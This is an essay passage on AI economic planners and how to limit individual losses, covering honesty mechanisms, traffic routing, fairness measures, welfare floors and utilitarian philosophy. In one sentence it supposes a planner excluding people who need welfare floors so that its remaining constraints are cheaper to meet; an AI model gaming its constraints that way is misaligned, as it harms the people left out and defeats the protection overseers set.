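No government appears to have given an AI system the authority to allocate resources across an economy. Albania has come closest, on a much smaller scale. Its prime minister named an AI system called Diella as the cabinet minister for public tenders in September 2025, according to Kazinform's *Albania appoints virtual minister to lead anti-corruption drive*. The Greek site Reporter.gr noted that the government had not explained how humans would supervise Diella or what would stop people from manipulating it.

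China plans on a far larger scale. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reports a target of integrating AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. The target is for using AI, not for letting it make the decisions, and *Plenums and Plans in China* (Harris, 2026) describes the five-year plans as having moved from directives to guidelines. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, relaying a report in *The Economist*, wrote in August 2026 that people in China were discussing an economy planned by AI instead of officials, though the idea has so far not gone beyond discussion.

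### Asking people what they lose

If the planner can't observe what people lose, it can ask them, but they may lie. Gmeiner and Harper expect them to, because in a planned economy the surest way to get ahead is to give the planner false information. They compare this with motorists who put mannequins in the passenger seat to use carpool lanes. Similarly, a driver who wants to avoid the night shift has a reason to call it unbearable.

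In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke published a method under which each person does best by reporting honestly. Everyone reports what a project is worth to them, and it goes ahead if the total is positive. Anyone whose report changes the decision then pays what the change costs everyone else. Suppose a new depot is worth 30 to A and 20 to B, and would cost C, who lives next door, 40. The total is +10, so the planner builds it.

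| Person | Value of the depot | Total for the other two | Payment | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +30 | −20 | 20 | +10 |
| B | +20 | −10 | 10 | +10 |
| C | −40 | +50 | 0 | −40 |

Without A's report, the total would be −20 and the planner would not build the depot. A's report therefore changes the decision and causes a net loss of 20 to B and C, so A pays 20. B pays 10 for the same reason. C's report does not change the decision, because the planner would build the depot without it, so C pays nothing but still loses 40.

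Lying doesn't help any of them. A could claim 300 and would still pay 20, because A's payment depends only on what the others report. If the depot were worth only 15 to A, an honest report would stop it, while a claim of 30 would get it built and make A pay 20 for something worth 15. C could stop the depot by claiming a loss of 60, but because that claim would change the decision, C would have to pay the 50 that A and B together would lose, in order to avoid a loss of 40.

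The method therefore reveals exactly how much C loses but does not compensate C. If C's objection succeeded, C would even have to pay for it. The 30 that A and B pay must go to somebody outside the group, or the method stops working. The depot was worth +10 to the three of them in total, but after this payment they end up 20 worse off.

Giving the 30 to C would leave C only 10 short, but C would soon see that a bigger claim brings in more money. Near the honest figure, C receives two more for each extra unit claimed. If C claims a loss of 49, the total is still positive, at +1, so the planner still builds the depot. A now pays 29 and B pays 19, so C receives 48 for a loss of 40 and comes out 8 ahead.

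A payment whose size doesn't depend on C's report would keep C honest. The planner could pay C a fixed sum, but it would have to guess the right amount, and it asked C in order to avoid guessing. Or it could promise C 50, the depot's whole value to A and B, whenever the depot goes ahead. C would then want the depot only if the real loss were below 50, which is also when the planner should build it, so C would have no reason to lie. But A and B together pay only 30. The planner would have to find another 20 from outside to compensate one person for a project that creates a gain of 10, and whoever provided the 20 would then bear a loss.

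Clarke's method also lets A and B collude. If the depot is worth only 1 to each of them but both claim 60, neither claim alone changes the decision, so they pay nothing, and C loses 40 while they gain 2 together. If people report in money, the method also favours the rich, as the Kaldor–Hicks test does.

The problem is easier when several people could bear the loss. Suppose three drivers would accept the night shift for 60, 90 and 120 pounds. The planner can choose the lowest bidder and pay him the second-lowest bid, as the economist William Vickrey proposed for auctions in 1961. The first driver is fully compensated, because he gets 90 pounds for a shift he would accept for 60, and he has no reason to exaggerate, because a bid above 90 would lose him the shift. This works because the drivers compete, but nobody else can offer to bear the depot's noise for less than C, who lives next to it.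 A planner can therefore often work out what to pay for work that many people could do, but it has much more trouble with losses that depend on where somebody lives or who they are.

### Mistakes a better computer would still make

Better computation should remove many needless losses. A planner that overlooks a simple swap between two drivers, or sends a half-empty van past the depot, is failing at arithmetic and coordination. Dapprich and Greenwood see the most promise for computation in these production problems. Faster computers also weaken Hayek's 1940 objection, because a planner that detects a shortage within an hour can change the plan before many people have gone without.

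Estimating what a loss means to a particular person is much harder. Suppose the planner's estimates for individual drivers are typically off by five hours, some too high and some too low. Over a hundred drivers the errors mostly cancel, so the average is off by only about half an hour, but the estimate for any one driver is still typically off by five hours. The planner can therefore be right that a rota is worthwhile overall and still be unable to tell reliably which drivers it hurts badly. If the errors are all in the same direction, perhaps because drivers are used to not complaining, averaging doesn't remove them.

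The planner is likely to make its worst errors about unusual people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that machine learning does badly in rare situations with little data, and that it predicts what people want less accurately when their tastes are peculiar. They expect these gaps to narrow as AI improves. But the driver who needs those ten hours to visit a dying parent is one of the rare cases, and a planner that goes by the typical driver will record the loss as minor.

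More data would help the planner detect people's losses. Gmeiner and Harper point out that smartphones already record where people go and whom they contact, so a planner with access to that data could probably infer the hospital visits. But it would have to monitor everyone to find the few people its plan would badly hurt, and many people would consider being monitored a loss in itself.

A planner that pays people according to the losses they claim gives them an incentive to exaggerate, and faster processing doesn't remove that incentive. Faster processing can expose some lies, such as when a driver claims to be at home with a sick child but his phone's location shows that he is at a racetrack.

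Even with complete and honest data, someone has to choose the planner's goal beforehand, just as someone has to choose the formula that scores the rota. Gmeiner and Harper describe a drug that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and gives a dying patient two or three more months. A planner whose goal is to preserve life will provide it, while one whose goal is the greatest improvement in health for the money will treat somebody else. This can happen even if both planners use the same figures, including the same figure for what the patient loses.

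Because the data will be unreliable, Gmeiner and Harper suggest allowing an AI planner to make only small changes at each step. This limit keeps any one mistake from doing much damage and gives people time to object. It works less well against a mistake that the planner keeps repeating. If the planner underestimates the same driver's loss by one hour every week, its total will be 52 hours too low after a year, and the error won't show up in its own figures unless the driver can challenge them.

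## Mathematical models: how much a limit on individual loss costs everyone else

Even with exact figures for every driver's loss, someone would still have to decide how large a loss to allow, and a stricter limit can reduce everyone else's gains. Road traffic is a good place to measure this effect because gains and losses are both counted in minutes. A planner that assigns each car a route can shorten the average journey, but often only by lengthening the journey for some drivers.

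### Two roads

Suppose a hundred drivers travel from the same suburb to the same town every morning. Road A is short but gets congested. It takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it, so 30 minutes if half of them use it and 60 if they all do. Road B is long and always takes 72 minutes, however many drivers use it.

If drivers choose their own routes, all hundred use A and take 60 minutes, which is still quicker than B. Traffic engineers call this a user equilibrium, meaning no driver can save time by switching routes. Every trip takes equally long, but this wastes time because each driver who joins A slows the others there and has no reason to take that delay into account.

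The system optimum is the division of traffic that gives the least total travel time. If a share x of the drivers uses A, the average journey takes 60x² + 72(1 − x) minutes. This is smallest at x = 0.6, where its slope, 120x − 72, equals zero. The planner therefore sends 60 drivers by A, which now takes 36 minutes, and 40 by B, which takes 72. The average falls from 60 minutes to 50.4. The 60 drivers on A save 24 minutes each, and the 40 on B lose 12 each.

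Suppose a rule forbids the planner from making anyone lose more than 6 minutes. Anyone on B loses 12, so the planner can't send anyone there, and all hundred drivers are back on A at 60 minutes each. The rule removes the whole gain. A limit of 11 minutes would do the same, while a limit of 12 would preserve all of it.

Some networks don't require this choice. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found that opening a new road can make every driver slower. Suppose there are two routes into town, each with one stretch that takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers on it and another that always takes 60 minutes. Half the drivers use each route, and everyone takes 90 minutes. The city then opens a shortcut that takes no time and lets drivers use both of the stretches that slow down with traffic. Each driver does better by taking it, so they all do, and everyone then takes 120 minutes. A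 planner that keeps everyone off the shortcut saves each driver 30 minutes, so nobody is worse off.

### Taking turns, or paying

On the first pair of roads, the 6-minute limit adds a lot to total travel time because it applies to every journey. If it applies to the working week instead, it adds nothing. The planner can divide the drivers into five groups of twenty and send two groups by B each day, so that everyone spends three days on A and two on B. Each driver then travels for 3 × 36 + 2 × 72 = 252 minutes a week, compared with 300 if the planner does nothing. Every driver saves 48 minutes, so the plan is a Pareto improvement over the week.

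A daily lottery evens out in the long run, as it did for the delivery rota, but not necessarily in any one week. In a given week, about nine drivers in a hundred draw B at least four times, spend 324 minutes or more on the road and end up worse off. A planner that keeps a record of whose turn it is avoids this.

Su, Alanqary and colleagues (2026), in *Average Unfairness in Routing Games*, give an example in which drivers can take turns within a single trip. The trip has two legs, each with a slow road and a fast one, and total travel time is lowest when half the traffic takes each road. If the same people get the slow road on both legs, they take twice as long as the others. If everyone gets one slow leg and one fast leg, all the journeys take the same time. In this example, the planner can therefore remove the inequality without changing total travel time.

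Rotation only works among people who can take each other's place. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places*, simulated fleets of self-driving cars on the street networks of Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco. Even after they allowed for trip length, delays clustered in particular districts, especially when they grouped trips by starting point. The clustering occurred under three methods of coordinating the cars and worsened as traffic grew. People in a badly placed district can take turns with their neighbours, but not with people across town.

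Hu and colleagues propose a remedy similar to rotation. Their software tracks how long each car has waited and uses its limited rerouting capacity on the cars that have waited longest. In their simulations, this reduced both the overall delay and the gap between districts. The software tracks waiting within a single trip, though, so it doesn't account for a commuter who is delayed every morning.

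The other remedy is to compensate the drivers who lose. The forty drivers on B lose 480 minutes in total. If each of the sixty winners gives up the equivalent of 8 minutes, the losers are fully compensated and each winner is still 16 minutes ahead. Drivers can't transfer time to each other, so the compensation has to be money or take some other form.

With a toll, the planner can arrange the payment without assigning drivers to roads. Suppose that a minute is worth the same amount of money to everyone and that the toll on A is worth 36 minutes, which is the total delay that one more driver there causes the others. A driver on A then spends 36 minutes driving and pays the equivalent of another 36, which together match the 72 minutes on B, so drivers divide themselves 60 to 40 between A and B. The toll raises the equivalent of 21.6 minutes per person. If the planner shares it out equally, everyone's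 trip takes the equivalent of 72 − 21.6 = 50.4 minutes, whichever road they took.

If drivers value their time differently, those who mind the longer journey least, or who have the least money, will choose B. The planner doesn't have to ask drivers about their losses, which they might misreport.

### Three measures of unfairness

Researchers usually measure the unfairness of a traffic plan as the ratio of two travel times for drivers with the same starting point and destination, but they differ over which times to compare.

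| Measure | What it compares | Result for roads A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded unfairness | The slowest driver's time with the fastest driver's | 72 ÷ 36 = 2 |
| User-equilibrium unfairness | The slowest driver's time with what drivers would take if left alone | 72 ÷ 60 = 1.2 |
| Average unfairness | The average time with the fastest driver's | 50.4 ÷ 36 = 1.4 |

Only user-equilibrium unfairness measures whether the planner has made anyone worse off than they would be without it. Loaded unfairness is closer to a measure of envy. Suppose road B took 60 minutes instead of 72. The planner would send half the drivers each way, so that A took 30 minutes and B took 60. Nobody's trip would take longer than without the planner, yet loaded unfairness would still be 2. A limit of 1.5 would make the planner move more drivers onto A, which would raise the average trip from 45 minutes to about 47 without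 preventing any losses.

There is a limit to how unfair a system optimum can be. A driver's marginal cost on a road is her own travel time plus the delay she causes everyone else. If the road takes ℓ(x) minutes when x drivers use it, the marginal cost is ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x), where ℓ′ is how fast that time rises with traffic. The steepness of a family of roads, γ, is the highest ratio of marginal cost to travel time that any of them can reach. Su and colleagues introduced average unfairness and, building on earlier proofs for the other two measures, show that none of the three can exceed γ at the optimum. For each measure, there are networks where it comes arbitrarily close to γ.

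The proof for loaded unfairness is short. At the optimum, every route in use has the same marginal cost, since otherwise moving a driver to another route would reduce total travel time. The slowest route takes no longer than this shared marginal cost, which is at most γ times the fastest route's time. On roads A and B, the shared marginal cost is 72 minutes, twice the travel time on A.

If travel times rise linearly with traffic, γ is 2, so no driver takes more than twice as long as another making the same trip. If the formula for travel time contains the nth power of traffic, γ is n + 1. The standard engineering formula contains a fourth power, so γ is 5. If one driver makes a trip in 20 minutes, the guarantee is only that no other driver takes more than 100 minutes.

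Su and colleagues prefer the average measure because a single outlier can dominate the other two. They prove that it is lower than loaded unfairness unless everyone's journey takes the same time. They also prove that a cap on average unfairness never adds more total time than the same cap on loaded unfairness, and that on parallel roads it adds less unless the loaded cap adds none. When they tested the two caps on four real road networks, the average cap gave a lower total time at all but one of the points they compared.

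Part of this result follows from the definitions, because any plan that satisfies the loaded cap also satisfies the average cap. With both caps at 1.2 on roads A and B, the loaded cap forces everyone onto A. The average cap lets the planner send about 29 drivers along B, which cuts the average journey to 51.1 minutes and keeps 92 per cent of the possible saving. But each of those drivers still loses 12 minutes. The average cap reduces the number of drivers who lose time without reducing how much each one loses, so it may fail to protect an outlier who needs protection.

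Average unfairness makes more sense if the planner assigns routes by lot because, as Su and colleagues point out, it is then the unfairness each driver can expect before the draw. If the same 29 people take road B every day, no driver's situation matches the average.

### Caps on real road networks

Jahn, Möhring and colleagues (2002), in *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*, calculated how much a cap on drivers' detours would add to total travel time in real cities. They imagined a navigation system that assigns every driver a route to minimise total travel time, but may not assign routes much longer than the best one available. They called the result a constrained system optimum.

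The system decides which routes are too long by using a fixed length for each one, which they called its normal length. They recommend using the time the route would take at user equilibrium. Under a 2 per cent cap, a route is acceptable if that time is at most 2 per cent longer than the quickest alternative's. The table gives total travel times for seven networks, each in its own units, and the share of the possible saving that the cap preserves. The last column shows how much longer than at equilibrium the journey takes for the driver who is worse off than 99 in every 100.

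| Network | Left alone | With 2% cap | No cap | Saving kept | Extra time, with cap / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 7,448 | 7,256 | 7,199 | 77% | 18% / 17% |
| Winnipeg | 857 | 842 | 841 | 94% | 2% / 7% |
| Chicago | 18,383 | 18,047 | 17,981 | 84% | 5% / 9% |
| Friedrichshain (Berlin) | 682 | 621 | 591 | 67% | 12% / 25% |
| Neukölln (Berlin) | 2,903 | 2,732 | 2,653 | 68% | 7% / 20% |
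| Three central Berlin districts | 1,845 | 1,762 | 1,726 | 70% | 5% / 13% |
| Berlin | 16,223 | 15,806 | 15,544 | 61% | 11% / 14% |

The percentages for Winnipeg and Chicago are rough, because the calculations were accurate only to about half a per cent and the whole possible saving there is about 2 per cent. Still, the cap preserved well over half the saving everywhere. In Neukölln, it cut the share of drivers whose journeys took at least a tenth longer than at equilibrium from 4.6 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

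A cap slows other drivers much less in Berlin than on roads A and B, probably because a city's street grid offers many routes that are nearly as quick as the best one. On the two roads, the only alternative is 20 per cent slower, so any cap below 20 per cent rules it out. A planner designed to avoid hurting people should therefore look for more alternatives before rejecting a cap as too great a burden on everyone else.

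The 2 per cent cap applies only to a route's normal length, which is fixed. Actual travel time depends on where the planner sends everyone else, so it can rise by more than 2 per cent. In Sioux Falls, one driver in a hundred took at least 18 per cent longer than at equilibrium despite the cap, slightly more than without it. Telling those drivers that there was a "2 per cent limit" would mislead them.

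The choice of baseline also matters, because a rule intended to protect individuals can hurt most of them if it compares their journeys with travel on empty roads. Jahn and colleagues tried measuring routes this way. In Neukölln, any cap tighter than 40 per cent then made total travel time longer than if the planner had done nothing, because it left too few routes for all the traffic. This cannot happen if the cap is based on equilibrium times, since the equilibrium itself always satisfies the cap and the planner can fall back on it. *Efficiency and fairness of system-optimal routing with user constraints* (2006) later proved that this version is efficient and close to fair.

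### The price of fairness

In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) studied how much total benefit can be lost when road space, money or anything else is divided fairly. They define the price of fairness as the fraction of the highest possible total that is lost under the fair plan.

They examine two kinds of fairness. Maximin makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Proportional fairness chooses a plan for which switching to any other would cause percentage losses that, added together, at least equal the total percentage gains. This plan also has the highest geometric mean, the third formula used to score the delivery rota.

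Suppose that the best outcome each of n people could have is equally good, and that the planner can mix any two plans in any proportion. The price of fairness is then at most

1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for maximin, and 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness.

| People | Maximin can cost up to | Proportional fairness can cost up to |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | 25% |
| 9 | 64% | 44% |
| 25 | 85% | 64% |
| 100 | 96% | 81% |

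A simple case reaches the maximin bound. Nine villages share one bus. Five lie along the main road and can be served at the same time, but the bus can serve each of the other four only separately. If the bus spends all day on the main road, those five villages each get a full day's service, a total of 5 days, and the other four get none. Maximin gives every village a fifth of a day, a total of 1.8 days, which is a loss of 64 per cent. Proportional fairness keeps the bus on the main road for five-ninths of the day and gives each outlying village one-ninth. The total is then about 3.2 days, a loss of 36 per cent.

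Later work has refined these results. *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) deals with the cases in which the 2011 bounds are exact. For proportional fairness, these are the cases in which n is a square number. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) adds bounds for people whose best possible outcomes differ.

Both bounds approach 100 per cent as the number of people grows, but they describe the worst possible case, in which helping a few people takes an extreme amount of resources. A planner can't use them to estimate how much would be lost to fairness in Winnipeg, so they aren't a strong argument against fairness, even in a country of millions.

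The percentage also depends on the baseline. The 6-minute limit on roads A and B makes the average journey 19 per cent longer than at the optimum, but it also eliminates 100 per cent of the saving. Proportional fairness, like maximin, does not limit how much any individual may lose.

### Floors, and a ratio of loss to gain

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show how to write limits on individual loss directly into a planner's calculation. They consider an AI system whose decisions affect many people who want different things. They summarise the system's effects as a list of numbers, ψ, showing how far its decisions move each feature that people care about. Another list, θₙ, shows how much each feature matters to person n. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results gives that person's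 welfare, θₙ·ψ.

The planner then chooses ψ to maximise the weighted sum of everyone's welfare, on condition that θₙ·ψ ≥ bₙ for every person n, where bₙ is a welfare floor, the lowest level that person may reach. The goal and the floors are linear, meaning that they contain no squares or products of the quantities the planner chooses, and computers routinely solve problems of this kind.

The solution is the same as if the planner had no floors but gave extra weight to some people. Person n's weight is wₙ + ηₙ instead of wₙ, and ηₙ is above zero only if the floor keeps that person from ending up worse off. ηₙ is also the rate at which the group's total welfare falls as that person's floor rises. A planner could publish these rates, and people could then argue about whether a particular protection was worth the loss. The rate never falls as a floor rises, so the first units of protection reduce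 total welfare the least.

The loss to everyone else changes gradually here because each person's welfare is an average over all the decisions the system makes. On roads A and B, it jumps between an 11-minute and a 12-minute limit. Drivers who take turns satisfy a floor of zero, although they lose 12 minutes on two days out of five. Averaging also limits what a floor can guarantee, because a person's average can be good even if one decision is disastrous for them.

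Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider a rule that lets a personal loss grow with the benefit to society. It requires that

(1 − γ) × personal loss ≤ γ × social gain,

where γ now stands for "public spirit", a number between 0 and 1, and the social gain is the weighted average change in everyone's welfare. At γ = 0, nobody may lose anything. With equal weights, the plan for roads A and B has a loss of 12 minutes and an average gain of 9.6, so it passes if γ is at least 0.56. The delivery rota costs one driver ten hours for an average gain of 0.89, so it needs a γ of about 0.92.

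Because the gain is an average, extra beneficiaries don't automatically justify a bigger sacrifice. If nobody gains more than an hour and γ is 0.9, no one may lose more than nine hours, even if a billion people benefit. Once γ is chosen, the rule sets a definite limit on individual loss, which Asimov's "minimally" left vague.

The paper tests welfare floors on real preferences, including those of 2,387 people who had chosen between answers from AI language models. Under three methods without floors, including maximising total welfare, some people did worse than if the system had picked answers at random. Floors prevented anyone from falling below the chosen level, but they reduced average welfare, and higher floors reduced it more.

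Most of that loss to everyone else came from a small number of people whose floors were hard to satisfy. Removing any one of them from the calculation made everyone else better off. A planner could misuse this finding by leaving out the people who need a floor, since the remaining floors could then be met with the least loss to others. A floor protects a driver only if the planner has no say over who is included in the calculation.

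### Known costs, comparable losses and obedience

All these models assume that the planner knows what its plan will do. Suppose that roadworks lengthen road B from 72 minutes to 90 after the planner has sent 40 drivers there. Each driver on B now loses 30 minutes instead of 12, yet the plan still looks like a modest success on average, because the average journey rises to 57.6 minutes, which is still better than 60.

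What people care about is harder to measure than travel time. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate it from people's choices, but when respondents compared the same two kidney patients more than once, they gave different answers on 6.9 per cent of the repeated questions. The researchers also assume that a fixed list of features captures everything that matters to people, and they acknowledge that their guarantees hold only approximately if the list leaves something out. The rotation on roads A and B shares minutes equally, but this does not mean that it shares losses equally, and the same is true of hours in the delivery rota.

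The city results all come from calculations or simulations. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) warn in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* that simulations of such systems rest on strong assumptions and may not reflect what happens in practice. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge making one of the strongest, that every driver uses the navigation system and obeys it, but they doubt that many drivers would give up a short route for the good of the community.

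They have reason to doubt it. A driver on road B who ignores the planner and takes A saves about 36 minutes. Having drivers take turns on B doesn't remove this temptation, because each can still save time by skipping their days on it. Even in Braess's network, where the planner makes everybody better off, a driver who takes the closed shortcut cuts her journey from 90 minutes to 60. People can also reject a plan outright, as parents in Boston did when an algorithm redrew their schools' timetable.

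A little disobedience barely changes the average. If ten of the 40 drivers assigned to B switch to A, the average journey lengthens from 50.4 minutes to 51, but the ten who switched take 42 minutes while the 30 who obeyed still take 72. The planner could allow for disobedience, as Asimov's Machines did with the steelworks, by telling 53 drivers to take B and expecting about 13 of them not to. The average would return to 50.4 minutes, but the losses would fall on the drivers who obeyed.

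## Moral philosophy: the case for adding up gains and losses

A cap that spares one driver a longer journey often lengthens the journeys of many others. Some philosophers and economists conclude that the planner should have no cap and should impose a small loss whenever others gain more in total. Their arguments start from very different premises, and one of the most persuasive works only if the losses don't keep falling on the same people.

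### Impartiality

The oldest argument starts from the idea that everyone counts equally. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, told his readers to add up an act's good effects on each person, add up its bad effects and "Take the balance." Henry Sidgwick later wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good is no more important than another's. If an hour of the driver's time counts the same as an hour of anyone else's, the driver's loss of 10 hours can't outweigh the others' gain of 99.

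It is hard to deny that a planner meant to serve everyone should be impartial, but impartiality requires only that the verdict stay the same when two people swap places. Rules other than adding up gains and losses can meet that requirement. Maximin, which judges a plan by its worst-off person, is just as impartial, and it rejects the delivery rota whoever the driver is. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Bentham never tried to justify adding in particular.

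A contributor to *Seq Rerun Torture vs Dust Specks*, a discussion page on the forum LessWrong, drew a surprising conclusion from that requirement using an example of a trillion people in different amounts of pain. Ten drivers are enough to make the argument. Suppose they have already lost 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 hours this month, and the planner must now take either one more hour from each of them or ten hours from the driver who has lost nothing. Both options leave the drivers with losses of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 hours, and differ only in which driver has which loss. A planner that ignores who bears each loss must therefore treat the ten losses of one hour and the single loss of ten hours as equally bad, even though the argument doesn't assume that losses add up.

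The argument works only because the drivers' earlier losses rise in equal steps. If all ten start level, the two plans produce different lists, and maximin favors the ten small losses. Someone who cares how much each person loses from each decision, and not only where everyone ends up, can also reject the conclusion, because one driver still loses ten hours at once.

### Harsanyi's veil and his theorem

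The economist John Harsanyi tried to give the missing reason for adding up gains and losses. In his first argument, from 1953, someone must choose how society will run without knowing who they will be, with an equal chance of being anyone in it. For this person, the rota is the same gamble as when the planner drew the driver by lot, and on average it is worth taking. But a lottery gives the driver a real chance of escaping. Harsanyi's chooser is imaginary, so the planner could send the same driver every week and still claim that the chooser would have agreed.

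Rawls later put people behind a similar "veil of ignorance" and concluded that they would choose maximin. For anyone who knows the odds, this is a very cautious rule. It means refusing a 99 per cent chance of any benefit, however large, to avoid a 1 per cent chance of ending up a minute worse off than anyone is now. Rawls's answer was that people behind his veil would have no odds to go by. The driver has a more basic objection to both men. He already knows that he lives nearest the depot, and it isn't clear why a choice he would have made without knowing this should bind him.

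Harsanyi's second argument, which doesn't need an imaginary chooser, is what economists now call the aggregation theorem. He set it out in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It concerns a fixed population and a planner that ranks lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Greaves's version assumes that the planner's ranking and the ranking of what is better for each individual both obey expected utility theory, so that a lottery's value is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It also assumes the ex ante Pareto principle, under which a lottery that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for somebody.

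From these assumptions it follows that the planner's score for an outcome x must take the form

w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where uᵢ(x) is how good x is for person i and each weight wᵢ is above zero.

Comparing Diamond's coin toss with Broome's lottery shows why benefits to different people can be added. Diamond's coin toss gives a benefit to either Adam or Eve, and Broome's lottery gives it to both or neither, with equal odds in each case. Adam and Eve each have a half chance of the benefit in either lottery, so by the Pareto principle the two lotteries are equally good. By expected utility theory, Diamond's is worth half of "Adam only" plus half of "Eve only", and Broome's is worth half of "both" plus half of "neither". These totals must be equal, so if "neither" scores zero, "both" is worth exactly "Adam only" plus "Eve only".

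Anyone who prefers Broome's lottery because Adam and Eve end up equal therefore has to reject one of the assumptions, and critics have challenged each one. According to Greaves, Diamond and the economist Amartya Sen doubted that an overall ranking has to obey expected utility theory, while people who value equality for its own sake have reason to reject the Pareto principle. The principle is also less convincing when people misjudge their chances. If each of the hundred believes that the computer will pick somebody else, all of them will welcome the rota, and one of them will be wrong. The economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argued that people have the final say about their tastes but that their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference.

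The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each person gets. John Weymark, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, therefore calls the results of Harsanyi's arguments "weighted utilitarian" rules. A planner that gave the driver a tenth of the weight it gave each other person would satisfy all the assumptions. To justify equal weights, one must also assume impartiality and have some way of putting different people's gains and losses on one scale.

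Sen and Weymark object mainly to the numbers that the planner adds up. Harsanyi used the scale that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had built from choices between gambles. Suppose a driver would accept at most a 1 in 50 chance of losing ten hours in return for otherwise gaining one hour. On this scale, his loss is 49 times as large as his gain, so with 99 winners and one loser the rota produces a net benefit of 50 times one driver's gain. A more cautious driver might refuse any risk above 1 in 200. His loss would be 199 times as large as his gain, so the rota would produce a net loss of 100 times that gain, and the planner should drop it.

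But the second driver may simply hate gambling, and suffer no more than the first from losing ten hours. If so, Sen and Weymark argue, the planner is adding up something other than well-being, and a theorem about that quantity doesn't support utilitarianism. For example, if the number on the gambling scale is always the square root of a person's well-being, the planner is adding up square roots, which gives extra weight to people who are badly off.

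Greaves replies that before decision theory, "well-being" had no precise scale for Harsanyi to get wrong. People could say that one outcome was better for the driver than another, but the meaning of the word didn't determine how much better. In her view, Harsanyi supplied the scale by definition, and the dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup". That may well clear Harsanyi of confusion, but the choice of scale matters just as much to the cautious driver, because he would avoid the shift under a scale based on gambles and might not under another.

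### Speed limits and headaches

One can argue that nearly everyone already adds up gains and losses, rather than prove that they add up. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, begins with the claim, appalling to most people, that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person if this were the only way to spare enough other people an hour's mild headache. He then turns to speed limits. A 50 mph limit across the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year, and the main loss would be convenience, yet few people think the government has a duty to impose it. If small conveniences can outweigh deaths, they can surely outweigh ten hours of a driver's free time.

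To escape this conclusion, a critic must find a relevant difference between the speed limit and the headaches. Norcross considers eight.

| Proposed difference | Norcross's reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody can identify the speed limit's victims | A governor who bombs a city to kill unknown survivors is no better than one who writes down their names first |
| There may be no fact about who would otherwise have lived | Suppose a random device is about to spare one of two prisoners. Whoever unplugs it does something as bad as killing one person, though neither prisoner was certain to live |
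| Voters chose the government that set the limit | Only about 39 per cent of eligible Americans voted in 1994, and children can't vote |
| The victims also benefit from fast roads | Some never use them, and it would not help to cure the victim's headache before killing her |
| Drivers accept the risk | Children don't, and many adults can't reach a shop or a doctor any other way |
| The extra deaths are only very likely | A shot to the head at close range is also only very likely to kill |
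| A high limit lets people die but doesn't kill them | It can't be worse to kill one person than to let everybody die, including that person |
| Nobody intends the deaths | It can't be worse to intend one death than to foresee everybody's |

He also combines the last two differences. Jane can stop a bomb from destroying all life on Earth only by shooting Dick, who would otherwise die in the explosion. Shooting him is an intentional killing, but it is plainly no worse than letting everyone die.

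Most of Norcross's replies succeed against each difference taken separately, but they are less convincing when the differences work together. A higher speed limit slightly raises nearly everyone's risk and gets nearly everyone to their destination sooner, so a commuter can approve of it for her own sake. This makes it more like drawing lots for the driver's job than like a rota that always picks the same man. Norcross answers that some victims get nothing from fast roads, which is true of a pedestrian who breathes the fumes. But that could be a reason to protect pedestrians rather than to stop caring who benefits.

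The argument also relies on what people already accept, which is less clear than it needs to be. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating points out that American environmental, health and safety rules commonly require more precaution than comparing total costs and benefits would justify. He thinks this is right, because serious physical injury takes away a person's ability to pursue almost any aim, and avoiding it should come before providing benefits. By his reasoning, a driver should get much less protection against losing an evening than against losing a leg.

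Some readers told Norcross that his argument had instead convinced them it was wrong not to impose the 50 mph limit. He replied that the same reasoning applies to a limit of 40, then 30, and then to banning private cars, and that very few people would go that far. Fried (2015) similarly argues that no critic of adding up has offered a coherent rule for risky conduct that isn't itself a form of adding up. A planner that could never expose anyone to a risk of serious harm couldn't send out any vans, because driving always carries some risk of that kind.

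Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, gives a second argument that does not depend on what governments do. He claims that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one in a million risk of dying. He also thinks it is better for people to run such small risks than for enough of them to have a moderate headache for a day. He concludes that enough headaches are worse than a death. The first claim is plausible because, if the risks are independent, the expected number of deaths is five, and the chance that more than one person dies is about 96 per cent. Critics can still object that each of the five million had an excellent chance of surviving, while the single victim had none.

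### From torture to dust specks

Norcross also argues for the same conclusion through a chain of small comparisons. Enough severe mutilations, each suffered by a different person, would be worse than one death. Enough slightly lesser injuries would be worse than those mutilations, and the comparisons continue down through broken ankles and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If every step makes things worse, and if "worse than" is transitive (when A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C), then some number of mild headaches is worse than a death.

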